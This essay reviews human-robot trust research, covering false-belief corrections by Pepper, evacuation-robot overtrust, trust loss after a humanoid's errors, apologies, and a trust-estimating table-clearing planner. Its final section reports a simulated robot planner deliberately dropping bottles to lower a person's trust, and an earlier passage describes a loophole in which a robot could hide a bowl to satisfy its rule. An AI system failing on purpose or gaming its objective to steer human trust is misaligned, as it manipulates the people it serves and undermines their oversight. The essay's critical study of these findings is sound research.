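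The experiment could have missed a modest effect. Hellou and colleagues state that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, but with two groups of this size, the difference would have to be about 0.57 for them to have that chance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 would take roughly 250 people in each group. The differences they observed were smaller still, at about 0.16 standard deviations for trust in performance and 0.06 for moral trust.

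The behavioural results were clearer. Only eight of the 50 people who heard the correction accepted it, although it was true every time. If all the trials followed the steps above, the correcting robot found the right order for those eight people, and the compliant robot for none. Correctly inferring a person's belief therefore improved the outcome in 16% of cases and made no difference in the rest.

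### The eight who accepted

Hellou and colleagues compared the eight people who accepted the correction with the 42 who refused it. Those who accepted it rated Pepper 1.75 points higher on moral trust, a significant difference, and also rated it higher for following instructions. The researchers suggest that successfully correcting a false belief may increase moral trust.

The comparison cannot show this because the participants, though randomly assigned to a robot, decided for themselves whether to accept what it told them. Some who accepted said that they believed in the precision of technology or that society in general trusts technology. People with that attitude might have rated Pepper highly whatever it did.

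The two groups also saw different endings before they rated Pepper. It found the right order for those who accepted its correction and the wrong one for those who refused. People may simply have preferred a robot that succeeded. The scores for following instructions support this explanation, because Pepper did what both groups told it to do, yet those who had refused its correction rated it lower.

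In a group of eight, one person changing a rating by four points would move the average by half a point. The researchers also made this comparison after the main one found nothing, and they tested eight measures, which makes a chance finding more likely. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly giving people a plain or a detailed correction and asking about trust before Pepper announces the result.

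### Was it unreasonable to refuse?

The 42 refusals of a true statement are not clear cases of undertrust, because the participants did not know that the statement was true. They had seen the balls go into the boxes, and then a robot they had just met told them that their memory was out of date.

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 2% chance that someone has swapped the balls. They also think that Pepper would report a swap 90% of the time if there had been one, and 10% of the time by mistake if there had not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a swap after Pepper's report is

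*P*(swap | report) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

In 1,000 such trials, the robot would report 18 of the 20 real swaps and 98 that never happened. A participant who refused the correction would be right about 84% of the time, even though the robot is usually reliable. (The match with the 16% who accepted is a coincidence.)

The answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions:

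| Chance of a swap before the report | Chance of a false report when there was no swap | Chance of a swap after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 16% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% |
| 20% | 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 1% | 96% |

With a 10% rate of false reports, anyone who had given a swap more than a 10% chance beforehand should have accepted the correction. People who know they are in an experiment, and have just left the room at the experimenter's request, might well start above that. But several participants said they trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a University of Toronto experiment in which 32 people met a Pepper robot and were more likely to trust its help when it assisted a person in charge than when it was in charge itself. In the ball task, believing the robot meant doubting what the person in charge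 had shown them.

Participants also had little basis for estimating how often Pepper made false reports. Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tested 155 people on a false-belief task about a robot and concluded that people struggle to keep track of what robots perceive and know. A participant in the ball task might not have known whether Pepper had watched the swap, could see into the boxes or was guessing.

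An explanation could have helped. Several participants said that Pepper would have been more persuasive if it had explained what might have happened, and Hellou and colleagues propose that in future it could say it saw the experimenter swap the red and green balls during the questionnaire. This would tell participants who swapped the balls and how Pepper knew. Suppose Pepper would give such a specific account after 60% of real swaps but only 0.5% of the time when there had been none. Hearing it would then raise the probability of a swap from 2% to 71%.

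The gain depends on the second of those figures. If Pepper would tell the same story after a camera error, the story should not change anyone's mind, however convincing it sounds. Hellou and colleagues conclude that robots need to correct beliefs persuasively, but persuasiveness alone would also lead people to accept false corrections. People followed Pepper's right advice 16% of the time. Calibrated trust also depends on how often they would follow wrong advice, which the experiment did not measure because Pepper never gave a false correction.

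Looking in the box would have settled the question. One participant opened the boxes early, and the researchers had to exclude that person's data. Outside an experiment, checking is often easy, and then even a 16% chance can be worth acting on. Ana can benefit from the robot's warning without believing it. If a ruined cake would be ten times as much trouble as tasting what is in the jar, she should taste it whenever the chance that it is salt exceeds 10%.

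What people already know seems to matter too. Most visitors to the fantasy festival gave way when the robot contradicted them, but most had only been guessing a date. The people in Manchester had seen the balls for themselves.

### When to speak, and about what

In *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution*, Devin and Alami (2016) describe a robot that shares the steps of a task with a person. If the person leaves or stops paying attention, they may miss something the robot has done. To help shared plans run more smoothly, the robot keeps an estimate of what the person knows about the surroundings and about the current goals, plans and actions, and supplies missing information they need without being intrusive. Hellou and colleagues cite this work and the maze experiment by Romeo and colleagues as evidence that theory of mind can improve efficiency and build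 trust over time. However, their own participants mostly turned down the information that would have made the task succeed.

*MindHelper* (2026) applies a similar restraint to household help. Its robot stays silent about a false belief until the belief interferes with what the person is doing. In one example, a man called David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot waits until he fails to find it, then brings it to him from the refrigerator. By then David has his own evidence that he was mistaken, which the participants in Manchester did not have when Pepper contradicted them.

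There is also evidence that well-chosen messages save time. *ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model of players' minds to decide what feedback to give in two simulated multi-agent games. It achieved a higher success rate and shorter completion times than the comparison systems, and users consistently preferred it. Large language models did worse, partly because their feedback was poorly timed.

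### A helper that assumes people will believe it

*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Hari and colleagues, 2022) describes a Pepper robot that decides whether someone needs help by comparing plans. In the paper's example, Alice puts a bowl in a cabinet and leaves the kitchen, and Bob moves the bowl to another cabinet. Alice then comes back and takes out a can of soup. Pepper infers that she wants to make soup, since the can would be useless for making coffee, the other likely goal. It works out the plan she probably has in mind, which starts with the first cabinet, and a second plan based on where the bowl really is. Pepper expects Alice's plan to fail although she expects it to work, so it looks for a way to remove the disagreement, such as telling her where the bowl is or putting it back where she left it.

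At first, this rule had a loophole. Pepper could also remove the disagreement by telling Alice that the bowl was not in the first cabinet and then hiding it somewhere new. They would agree that neither plan worked, but Alice would still have no bowl. Shvo and colleagues therefore also required the two to agree on at least one plan that works.

The software represents a belief as something a person either holds or does not, with no degrees of confidence. It also assumes that telling Alice where the bowl is makes her believe it. The ball task suggests this assumption can fail badly, since 42 of 50 people kept their old belief. Hellou and colleagues' network can at least represent a refusal, because it has separate variables for the person's answer and their updated belief.

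Shvo and colleagues measured how much their robot helped simulated people by comparing the effort those people needed to reach a goal with and without the robot. The benefit was greatest where a mistake could not be undone. In one scene, Bob wants to tell Alice a secret about Eve's birthday party and doesn't realise that Eve is just outside the door. Without help, his plan fails permanently. In simple scenes, the software took under 1.5 seconds to infer the goal and under 2.5 seconds to find a remedy, but in more complex scenes finding a remedy could take up to five minutes.

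They also showed people videos of Pepper in three scenes: the kitchen, the birthday secret and a missing phone charger. One group saw the robot with theory of mind and another saw it without. The reported rankings imply about 80 viewers in all. Viewers rated the robot on four scales, none of which measured trust: how well it recognised, predicted and adapted to people's thoughts, and how helpful it was. The first group gave significantly higher ratings on all four scales in every scene. A randomly chosen viewer from the first group would give a higher helpfulness rating than one from the second about 86% of the time for the kitchen scene, and about 80% for the other two.

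Unlike the participants in the ball task, these viewers watched someone else receive the help, and the videos could show them that the robot was right. People may well admire a robot for making a correction they can see is true, but the person being corrected usually cannot see this. The videos also made Pepper look more dexterous than it was. The researchers programmed its arm movements for each scene, paused the recording to put the charger in its hand, and closed the door themselves.

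### The hierarchical model and a closed box

The tidying robot from *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, by many of the researchers behind the ball task, had a more ambitious model. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it Hierarchical Bayesian Theory of Mind. It keeps a probability for every possible arrangement of the toys and revises these as the person sees more. In simplified form, the rule for an arrangement *w*′ is

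*b*′(*w*′) ∝ *P*(*o* | *w*′) × Σ *P*(*w*′ | *w*, *a*) × *b*(*w*)

The old belief *b*(*w*) is how likely the person thought each earlier arrangement *w* was. The sum updates this belief to account for the robot's action *a*, such as picking up a toy. The first term then gives more weight to arrangements that fit what the person has now observed, *o*.

"Hierarchical" means that the robot plans the job in stages. To keep the calculation manageable, it scores each action by adding the action's value in the current stage to its value for later stages. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 simulated runs and swapped the toys in half of them. In the two test cases they describe, the model correctly inferred that the person preferred the ball, even while the person was wrong about where it was. Once only one toy was left, the model's estimate of the preference fell back to nearly even, because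 the robot would do the same thing next whichever toy the person preferred.

The online participants rated the version that considered both wishes and beliefs as significantly more competent than the two versions that ignored beliefs. There was no such difference in the ball task. One reason may be that the simulated robot had gone to the toy before it reported the swap, so people could easily accept that it knew, while Pepper made its claim about closed boxes. The online robots also differed in both their actions and their explanations. These reasons are guesses, because neither study varied these features separately.

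A robot can sometimes help without needing to be believed, by changing the situation itself. In the videos that Shvo and colleagues showed, Pepper fetched a spare charger and closed the door on Eve. This works only if the robot is right about both the person's goal and the facts. In some simulations, the researchers gave the robot false beliefs, and its advice could then send people to the wrong place and lengthen their search. People can refuse bad advice, as most of the Manchester participants refused good advice, but they may not notice when a robot has already acted on a mistake, for example by closing a door.

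## Two experiments on robot errors: a fire alarm and an expressive humanoid

In the ball task, most people rejected a true statement from a robot that had just pointed to the right box. In a staged fire, people followed a guide robot towards an unfamiliar exit, even if it had guided them badly a few minutes earlier. By contrast, a conversational robot in a 2026 experiment lost more than half its influence once it began making mistakes. The fire and 2026 experiments were both Wizard of Oz studies, and neither robot modelled anyone's goals or beliefs.

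### The fire alarm

The staged fire comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know what the experiment was about. Each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

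The participants then closed the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the experimenters filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the doorway they had entered by, which had exit signs.

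All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) mentions four others, two who never left the room and two whom the researchers excluded. The group of 13 was small. Even if a fifth of all people would abandon a robot after such a detour, a group that size would include none of them about 5% of the time.

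The researchers tried other kinds of failure with the remaining 16 volunteers. In one test, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it made its error during the emergency, pointing to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the 26 from the main experiment, 11 followed, two waited and three left.

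Most of the people the robot directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in. Some may have been waiting for better instructions, which is risky in a fire but isn't the same as obeying the robot. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers could stop people from following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency, and even that did not work on everyone.

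### Overtrust or a reasonable choice?

Some participants said they had followed the robot because of its sign. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. They also considered that participants may have sensed they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. In those cases, participants could have followed the robot without trusting it, since trust in Lee and See's sense requires some vulnerability.

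Suppose instead that a participant believed in the fire. She has to judge whether the robot's route or the way she came in is more likely to be safe. Before the detour, she might have given the robot's route a 95% chance of being safe, and afterwards 75%. But smoke now fills the hallway she came through, so she gives that route only 60%. She would follow the robot with or without the detour, so an experimenter who records only her route would not detect the 20-point loss of trust. If the hallway had been clear and she had given it 90%, the same loss would have changed her decision.

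There are also good reasons to think that an emergency robot might have useful information. Wagner points out in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that exit signs can be confusing and that an exit may be blocked or overcrowded, while a robot could adapt its directions to the emergency. In the main experiment, the robot did point to a real exit. Its bad route to a conference room is some evidence that it navigates poorly, but it did eventually reach the room.

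This defence is much weaker for the people who headed for the dark room, because they could see that the advice was poor. It is also hard to defend following a robot that an experimenter has just described as broken, unless the person thought someone had repaired it. These two tests are better evidence of overtrust than the main experiment, but they involved few people.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, define overtrust as underestimating the harm that a robot's advice could do, the probability that the advice is wrong, or both. This definition concerns beliefs, but they measure overtrust by whether people follow the robot. By that measure, a participant who correctly thinks the robot is unreliable, but follows it because they think the smoke is worse, would count as overtrusting it.

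Their own design addresses several weaknesses of the staged fire. Participants wear a virtual-reality headset and tour university buildings with a robot, which reminds them that they can go anywhere and use any exit. In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It then tells people to hide instead of using nearby exits, and finally tries to lead them towards the gunman. In a baseline condition, which the staged fire lacked, the robot announces that it is powering down and gives no advice. This shows what people would do by themselves.

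### Later evacuations and online mazes

Wagner and other researchers repeated the surprise alarm on a larger scale in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023). They set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. This confirms that people readily follow a guide robot, but the reported result does not show how they would treat one that had already failed.

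Other people may have more authority than a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which participants could follow either a robot or groups of people running towards a different exit. Most followed the crowd. In the 2016 experiment, the participant had no crowd to follow.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, got a very different result with online mazes. Before each of two mazes, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. The guide either went straight to the exit, found it after a long search, or stopped at a place with no exit. In one experiment, 106 people could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for escaping quickly. In the other, 129 people imagined they were in a burning or otherwise dangerous building and "survived" only if they got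 out within 60 seconds.

The table shows what happened before the second maze among people who had used the robot in the first.

| What was at stake | Robot in the first maze | Used the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Went straight to the exit | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus | Failed or took a long route | 70% | 40% |
| Survival | Went straight to the exit | 97% | 90% |
| Survival | Failed or took a long route | 50% | 35% |

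When only a bonus was at stake, many people used a robot they did not trust. Of the 20 who did so after it had failed, 12 said they were curious. In the experiment where people pretended their survival was at stake, their choices followed their stated trust much more closely, and half abandoned the robot after it failed. They were also warier at the start, with 70% choosing the robot compared with 85% in the bonus experiment.

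Robinette and colleagues could not say whether the online or the physical emergency was closer to real life. Online participants were safe at home and may not have felt afraid. But they had seen the robot fail at the same task they were about to give it, and they could decide before the clock started. Participants in the building had seen it fail at a different task, and then opened a door to find smoke and a robot already pointing the way.

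Other research has found that people rely too much on robots in experiments without a fire or a chase. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which a robot sometimes disagreed with people's first judgement. About two-thirds changed their minds when it disagreed, although the researchers had told them that its abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong. The advice was random, so following it could make people more accurate only by luck.

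### The expressive humanoid

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied robot errors in a conversation instead of an emergency. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with the humanoid robot Pepper, which an operator secretly controlled from a script. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while listening. The others met a Pepper that followed the same script but stayed still and gave no such signals.

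Each participant interacted with the robot three times. Each interaction began with four minutes of casual conversation, on subjects such as travel or music, and then came two joint tasks. In the first task, the participant imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper then argued for one of the others. In the second, the participant ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could then change the ranking.

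Pepper made no errors in the first two interactions. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons for its choices, interrupted, and asked participants to repeat themselves. The researchers measured reliance from video recordings by counting how often participants changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. They also gave participants questionnaires on trust and rapport after each interaction.

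Stated trust fell sharply for both versions of the robot, and Pepper's influence on decisions fell by more than half. This seems to be the opposite of what happened in the staged fire. However, the drop in influence does not necessarily show that people overreacted, because Pepper's arguments had become illogical. Participants who judged each argument on its merits would have changed their minds less often, even if their opinion of the robot had stayed the same. The tasks also had no obviously correct answers, so the influence measure reflects how persuasive Pepper was, not whether people could tell good advice from bad.

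### Does an expressive robot's error count as a social violation?

In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) make the more ambitious claim that people see a motionless robot's error as a technical malfunction, but the same error from an expressive robot as a breach of social rules. If so, people may react as though a robot had betrayed them, even if Wacquez and colleagues are right that a robot cannot betray anyone.

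The main evidence comes from a forehead sensor that used near-infrared light to track oxygen levels in the front of participants' brains while they talked. The researchers focused on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps monitor uncertainty and broken expectations, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people infer what others intend. When the expressive robot made errors, activity in both areas rose and became more closely linked. The researchers did not find this pattern in people who met the motionless robot.

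They also measured oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, in three saliva samples. People with higher oxytocin during the expressive robot's errors tended to trust it less and follow less of its advice. The researchers suggest that the hormone may sometimes make people more vigilant. In exploratory analyses, closer links between the two brain areas predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence from the robot.

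This chain is plausible, but each group had only about 25 people. In a group of that size, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. The absence of the pattern in the other group is also weak evidence that the groups differ. A correlation of 0.5 in one group would be statistically significant and a correlation of 0.1 in the other would not, but the difference between the two correlations would not be significant. The researchers also did not manipulate anyone's oxytocin, so the analysis cannot show that the hormone caused the loss of trust.

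The errors came last in the sequence Drexel described, so boredom or tiredness after two hours could have contributed to the changes. Topoglu and colleagues checked for this with data in which the order varied and the measurements were further apart in time. The results were in the same direction, but the researchers call the support "small".

Brain activity is also only indirect evidence of what someone is thinking. The same areas might become more active because an expressive robot holds people's attention, or because the contrast between its attentive nods and its irrelevant remarks is confusing. Both versions of the robot also broke social rules, because interrupting someone is rude whether or not the robot moves. A stronger test would compare these errors with purely technical ones, such as a frozen arm or a failed loudspeaker, in both versions. If expressiveness changes how people interpret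 errors, it should have a larger effect for one kind of error than the other.

The published accounts differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot than with the motionless one. Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged trust and influence with both robots, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors. Drexel reports that trust fell sharply with both, but that only the loss of trust in the expressive robot affected people's decisions. Drexel also reports that oxytocin rose with both robots, while Ayaz and colleagues mention a rise only with the expressive one.

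The safest conclusion is that errors reduced trust in both robots, and that expressiveness changed the relationship between people's bodily reactions, trust and decisions. All the participants were men, and they met only one model of robot. In an emergency, a human-like appearance may instead encourage misplaced trust. Holbrook and colleagues report that people were especially likely to follow robots with human-like bodies away from marked exits and towards obvious danger.

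### Apologies, promises and the robot's apparent mind

If people treat an error as bad manners, an apology should help. Ayaz and colleagues plan to study this next, and other researchers have already tested apologies from less expressive robots.

The timing of a robot's attempt to regain trust seems to matter. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested a robot that apologised, promised to do better or gave extra reasons to trust it. Each method could restore trust if the robot used it when asking people to follow it again, but not immediately after the mistake. A person who hears an apology when deciding whether to follow the robot has it fresh in mind, along with any new information it contains.

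Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Esterwood describes a virtual warehouse in which a person and a robot put ten boxes on a conveyor belt. When the robot brings the wrong box, the person can see the lost time and points. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports on an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that apologised, denied its mistakes, explained them or promised to be trustworthy. After three mistakes, none of these strategies had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

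Esterwood and Robert have also studied whether attributing a mind to a robot changes how well such strategies work. An apology may mean more to someone who thinks the robot can feel regret, and a promise to someone who thinks it has intentions. They concluded that these differences matter particularly for apologies and denials. An apology could therefore work on people who see a mind in the robot but irritate everyone else, and an average result would hide this. Its success would depend on what people believe about the robot, and would not show that the robot had become more reliable.

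*Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that a robot lost more trust when it made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared failures of competence with failures of integrity. Competence failures did more damage to trust in the robot's performance, while integrity failures did more damage to moral trust. People were also more uncomfortable when the robot denied the error than when it apologised or compensated for it.

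### A sad face on a building site

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) combined a facial expression with an apology. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks like those on a building site. In one, the robot delivered foam blocks for a small wall, and in the other it reported how many bricks were left in storage. After a success, it showed a happy face and gave a short confirmation. After a scripted failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance.

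| Average trust (0 to 100) | Delivering blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Trust had started at 65.3. After the apology, participants regained 44% of the trust lost in the delivery task and 38% of the trust lost in the counting task. But every participant received the apology, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have recovered without it. Some people may have become less annoyed anyway by the time they answered the questions again.

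The recovery was also uneven in the delivery task, where ratings of the robot's warmth and communication returned to the high 70s but ratings of its competence rose only to the low 60s. This seems sensible, because an apology shows good manners but gives no evidence that the robot can now find the right block. A single trust score combines both kinds of rating, so readers could conclude that people expect better performance when they mostly find the robot pleasant.

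After one failure, 90% of participants said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After a second failure, in the other task, this fell to 63%. Naderi and colleagues also compared the five people with the most positive attitudes to robots and the five with the most negative. After the first failure, the negative group's trust fell further when the robot apologised. Some of them explained that, on a noisy building site with little time, they would prefer the robot to fix the problem. Groups this small provide only weak evidence that apologies can reduce trust.

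### Why errors mattered more in some experiments

The timing of the error explains much of the difference between the staged fire and the conversations with Pepper. The guide robot finished its detour before the alarm went off, and it was looking for a conference room, which is a different task from finding a safe exit. Pepper's errors were in the advice itself, and an illogical argument gives people a reason to ignore that argument, whatever they think of the robot in general. In the tests where the guide robot made errors during the emergency, some people stopped following it, which fits this pattern.

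The participants also faced different alternatives. Pepper's partners had already chosen an item or ranked the paintings, so they could ignore the robot by doing nothing. People who opened the door onto a smoky hallway had to go somewhere, and the robot immediately offered a direction. To leave by the familiar door, they had to walk away from a robot presented as a guide for this situation.

High stakes alone do not seem to explain why people followed the guide robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may increase reliance, partly because people can shift responsibility to the robot. Yet in the online mazes, people were less forgiving when their imaginary survival was at stake than when they could lose a dollar. Time pressure may have mattered more than danger in the building, since participants had little time to think about the earlier detour, but these experiments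 did not test the two separately.

The two experiments also use different measures. A questionnaire can record a loss of trust that is too small to change which exit someone chooses. At the festival in Barcelona, people gave a robot lower ratings after it got a date wrong, but the error had no detectable effect on whether they followed its later advice. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, people helping a robot through a maze showed more trust in one with a modern synthetic voice than in one with a default voice, but reported the opposite in questionnaires. In the staged fire, the detour may therefore have lowered trust in the robot without changing anyone's route.

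To keep their trust calibrated, people should count an error against a robot only as far as it bears on the current decision. If Ana's kitchen robot puts a mug in the wrong cupboard in the morning and warns her of a gas leak in the evening, she should probably leave the house, because responding to a false alarm would take only a few minutes. If it then directs her into a locked storeroom, she should find another way out. Robinette told R&D World that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them. To time such a warning well, a robot would need some estimate of how much a person trusts it, which the table-clearing robot was built to make.

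## The table-clearing robot: planning with an estimate of human trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that estimates how much a person trusts it and chooses its actions accordingly, whereas the robot in the sticker game estimated whether to trust the people around it. Estimating a person's trust in the robot is a narrow form of second-order theory of mind.

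The robot, an arm that does not speak, helps a person clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. It reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or takes the object themselves. In one of the team's studies, inexperienced people often stopped the robot from moving the glass, although it could handle every object. The researchers scored each outcome as follows.

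| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot clears the object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Planning when part of the situation is hidden

Engineers often describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

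A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a version for tasks in which the robot cannot see the whole state. The robot receives observations that give clues to the hidden part, and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each value the hidden part might have. Its policy then chooses actions based on this belief. The table-clearing task has these parts:

- the visible state is which objects are still on the table
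- the hidden state is the person's trust, θ, from 1 to 7
- the actions are reaching for any of the remaining objects
- the observations are whether the person steps in and whether the robot succeeds
- the rewards are the scores above, with each step counting 1% less than the one before

After each step, the robot updates its belief *b*(θ) with a form of Bayes' rule:

*b*′(θ′) ∝ Σ *P*(θ′ | θ, *e*) × *P*(*a* | θ) × *b*(θ)

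*P*(*a* | θ) is the probability that someone with trust θ would do what the person just did, and *P*(θ′ | θ, *e*) is the probability that the outcome *e* then changes their trust to θ′. The sum covers every possible earlier level of trust.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to Ana's trust being 2 or 6. It reaches for the glass, which she would let it take 20% of the time if her trust were 2 and 80% of the time if it were 6. If she stops it, the probability that her trust was 2 rises from 50% to 80%. Reaching for a bottle would have revealed much less, because she would probably let the robot take a bottle at either level of trust.

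Chen and colleagues assume that the single number θ sums up everything the person has seen the robot do. Without this assumption, the planner would have to account for every possible history, and the number of histories grows quickly with each step.

### How trust changes and when people step in

To learn how trust changes, the researchers used data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. Participants chose whether to step in each time, saw the result, and then rated the robot's predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed. The model that the researchers fitted to these ratings is

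θ′ ~ *N*(αₑθ + βₑ, σₑ)

The new level of trust follows a bell curve centred on αₑθ + βₑ, where θ is the current level of trust, with a separate α, β and spread σ for each outcome, such as "cleared the can". Suppose α is 0.75 for both success and failure, and β is 1.75 for success and 0.25 for failure. A success then raises trust from 3 to 4, or from 5 to 5.5, while a failure lowers it from 3 to 2.5, or from 5 to 4. The fitted model had the same general pattern, in which people with more trust gained less from a success and lost more from a failure. When the person stepped in, trust stayed about the same or fell slightly.

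A second model predicts whether the person will step in. It first converts trust into the person's estimate *c* of the chance that the robot will succeed with this object, and then converts that into the probability that they let it try:

*c* = *S*(γθ + η)

*P*(let it try) = *S*(*c* × *r*₊ + (1 − *c*) × *r*₋)

The function *S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. γ and η are fitted separately for each object, and *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the object's scores for success and failure. The second line is noisily rational choice again, with β fixed at 1. For the glass, the expected score is 3*c* − 9(1 − *c*), so Ana should let the robot try only if she thinks it has more than a 75% chance of success. For a bottle, letting the robot try can never lower her score.

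The evidence that people's choices depended on trust was modest. The model that included trust had a log-likelihood of −153.4, slightly better than the −156.4 of a model in which people's estimates never changed, but the trust model had at least three more adjustable numbers. A standard test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.11, if these log-likelihoods are close to the highest each model could reach.

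### Why the bottle comes before the glass

Suppose only a bottle and the glass remain, and Ana's trust is 3. She gives the robot a 90% chance of success with the bottle and 70% with the glass. By the formula, she would let it take the bottle 71% of the time and the glass 35% of the time. If she sees it succeed with the bottle, her trust rises to 4 and her estimate for the glass rises to 80%, so she would let it take the glass 65% of the time. Assume that the robot never drops anything and that nothing else changes her mind.

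If the robot starts with the bottle, its chance of getting to take the glass is 0.71 × 65% + 0.29 × 35%, or about 56%.

| | Bottle first | Glass first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana lets it take the bottle | 71% | 71% |
| Chance that Ana lets it take the glass | 56% | 35% |
| Expected score from the bottle | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expected score from the glass | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.8 |

A planner that considers only the next step would choose the glass first, since it is worth 1.1 now and the bottle only 0.7. If the planner also accounts for trust, it starts with the bottle, because success there makes Ana more willing to let the robot take the glass.

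*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes measuring miscalibrated trust by the reward a team loses because of it. If Ana knew that the robot never dropped anything and acted on this, the team would score 4. Her mistrust therefore loses the team 2.2 points with the glass first and 1.6 with the bottle first, so a better order reduces this loss but does not remove it.

### The experiments with people

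Chen and colleagues compared their planner with a "myopic" one that ignored trust and took the objects in order of value, starting with the glass. The robot always succeeded. It estimated trust only from what happened during the task, not from participants' questionnaires.

| | Online videos | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (trust planner / myopic planner) | 101 / 100 | 10 / 10 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
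| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
| p-value for the higher total score | 0.006 | 0.004 |

With the trust planner, the robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last, and people intervened less often when it reached for valuable objects. Yet average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners. The researchers suggest that early successes raise trust more than late ones, so a robot using the myopic planner gained a lot of trust if it was allowed to clear the glass at the start. The trust planner seems to have helped mainly by having the robot attempt the glass when people already had some trust in the robot.

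The experiments do not show that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust. The researchers did not test a fixed rule of taking the cheapest objects first, which would have produced a similar order without a POMDP. Because the robot never failed, every intervention was unnecessary, and any method that made people step in less would have improved the score. The results show that people let a competent robot do more, but the experiments did not test whether people could tell when to stop a robot that was about to fail.

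### What the planner does when trust is too high

The researchers studied that problem in simulation, with a robot that dropped the glass nine times out of ten. Letting this robot take the glass had an expected score of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8, so the person should step in. The planner had the robot reach for the glass first, because people are most likely to step in before they have seen the robot succeed.

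Chen and colleagues then cut the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The robot began with the can to test the person's trust. If the person stopped it, the robot went on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person let it continue, it deliberately dropped the bottles to lower the person's trust and make them likely to step in when it reached for the glass.

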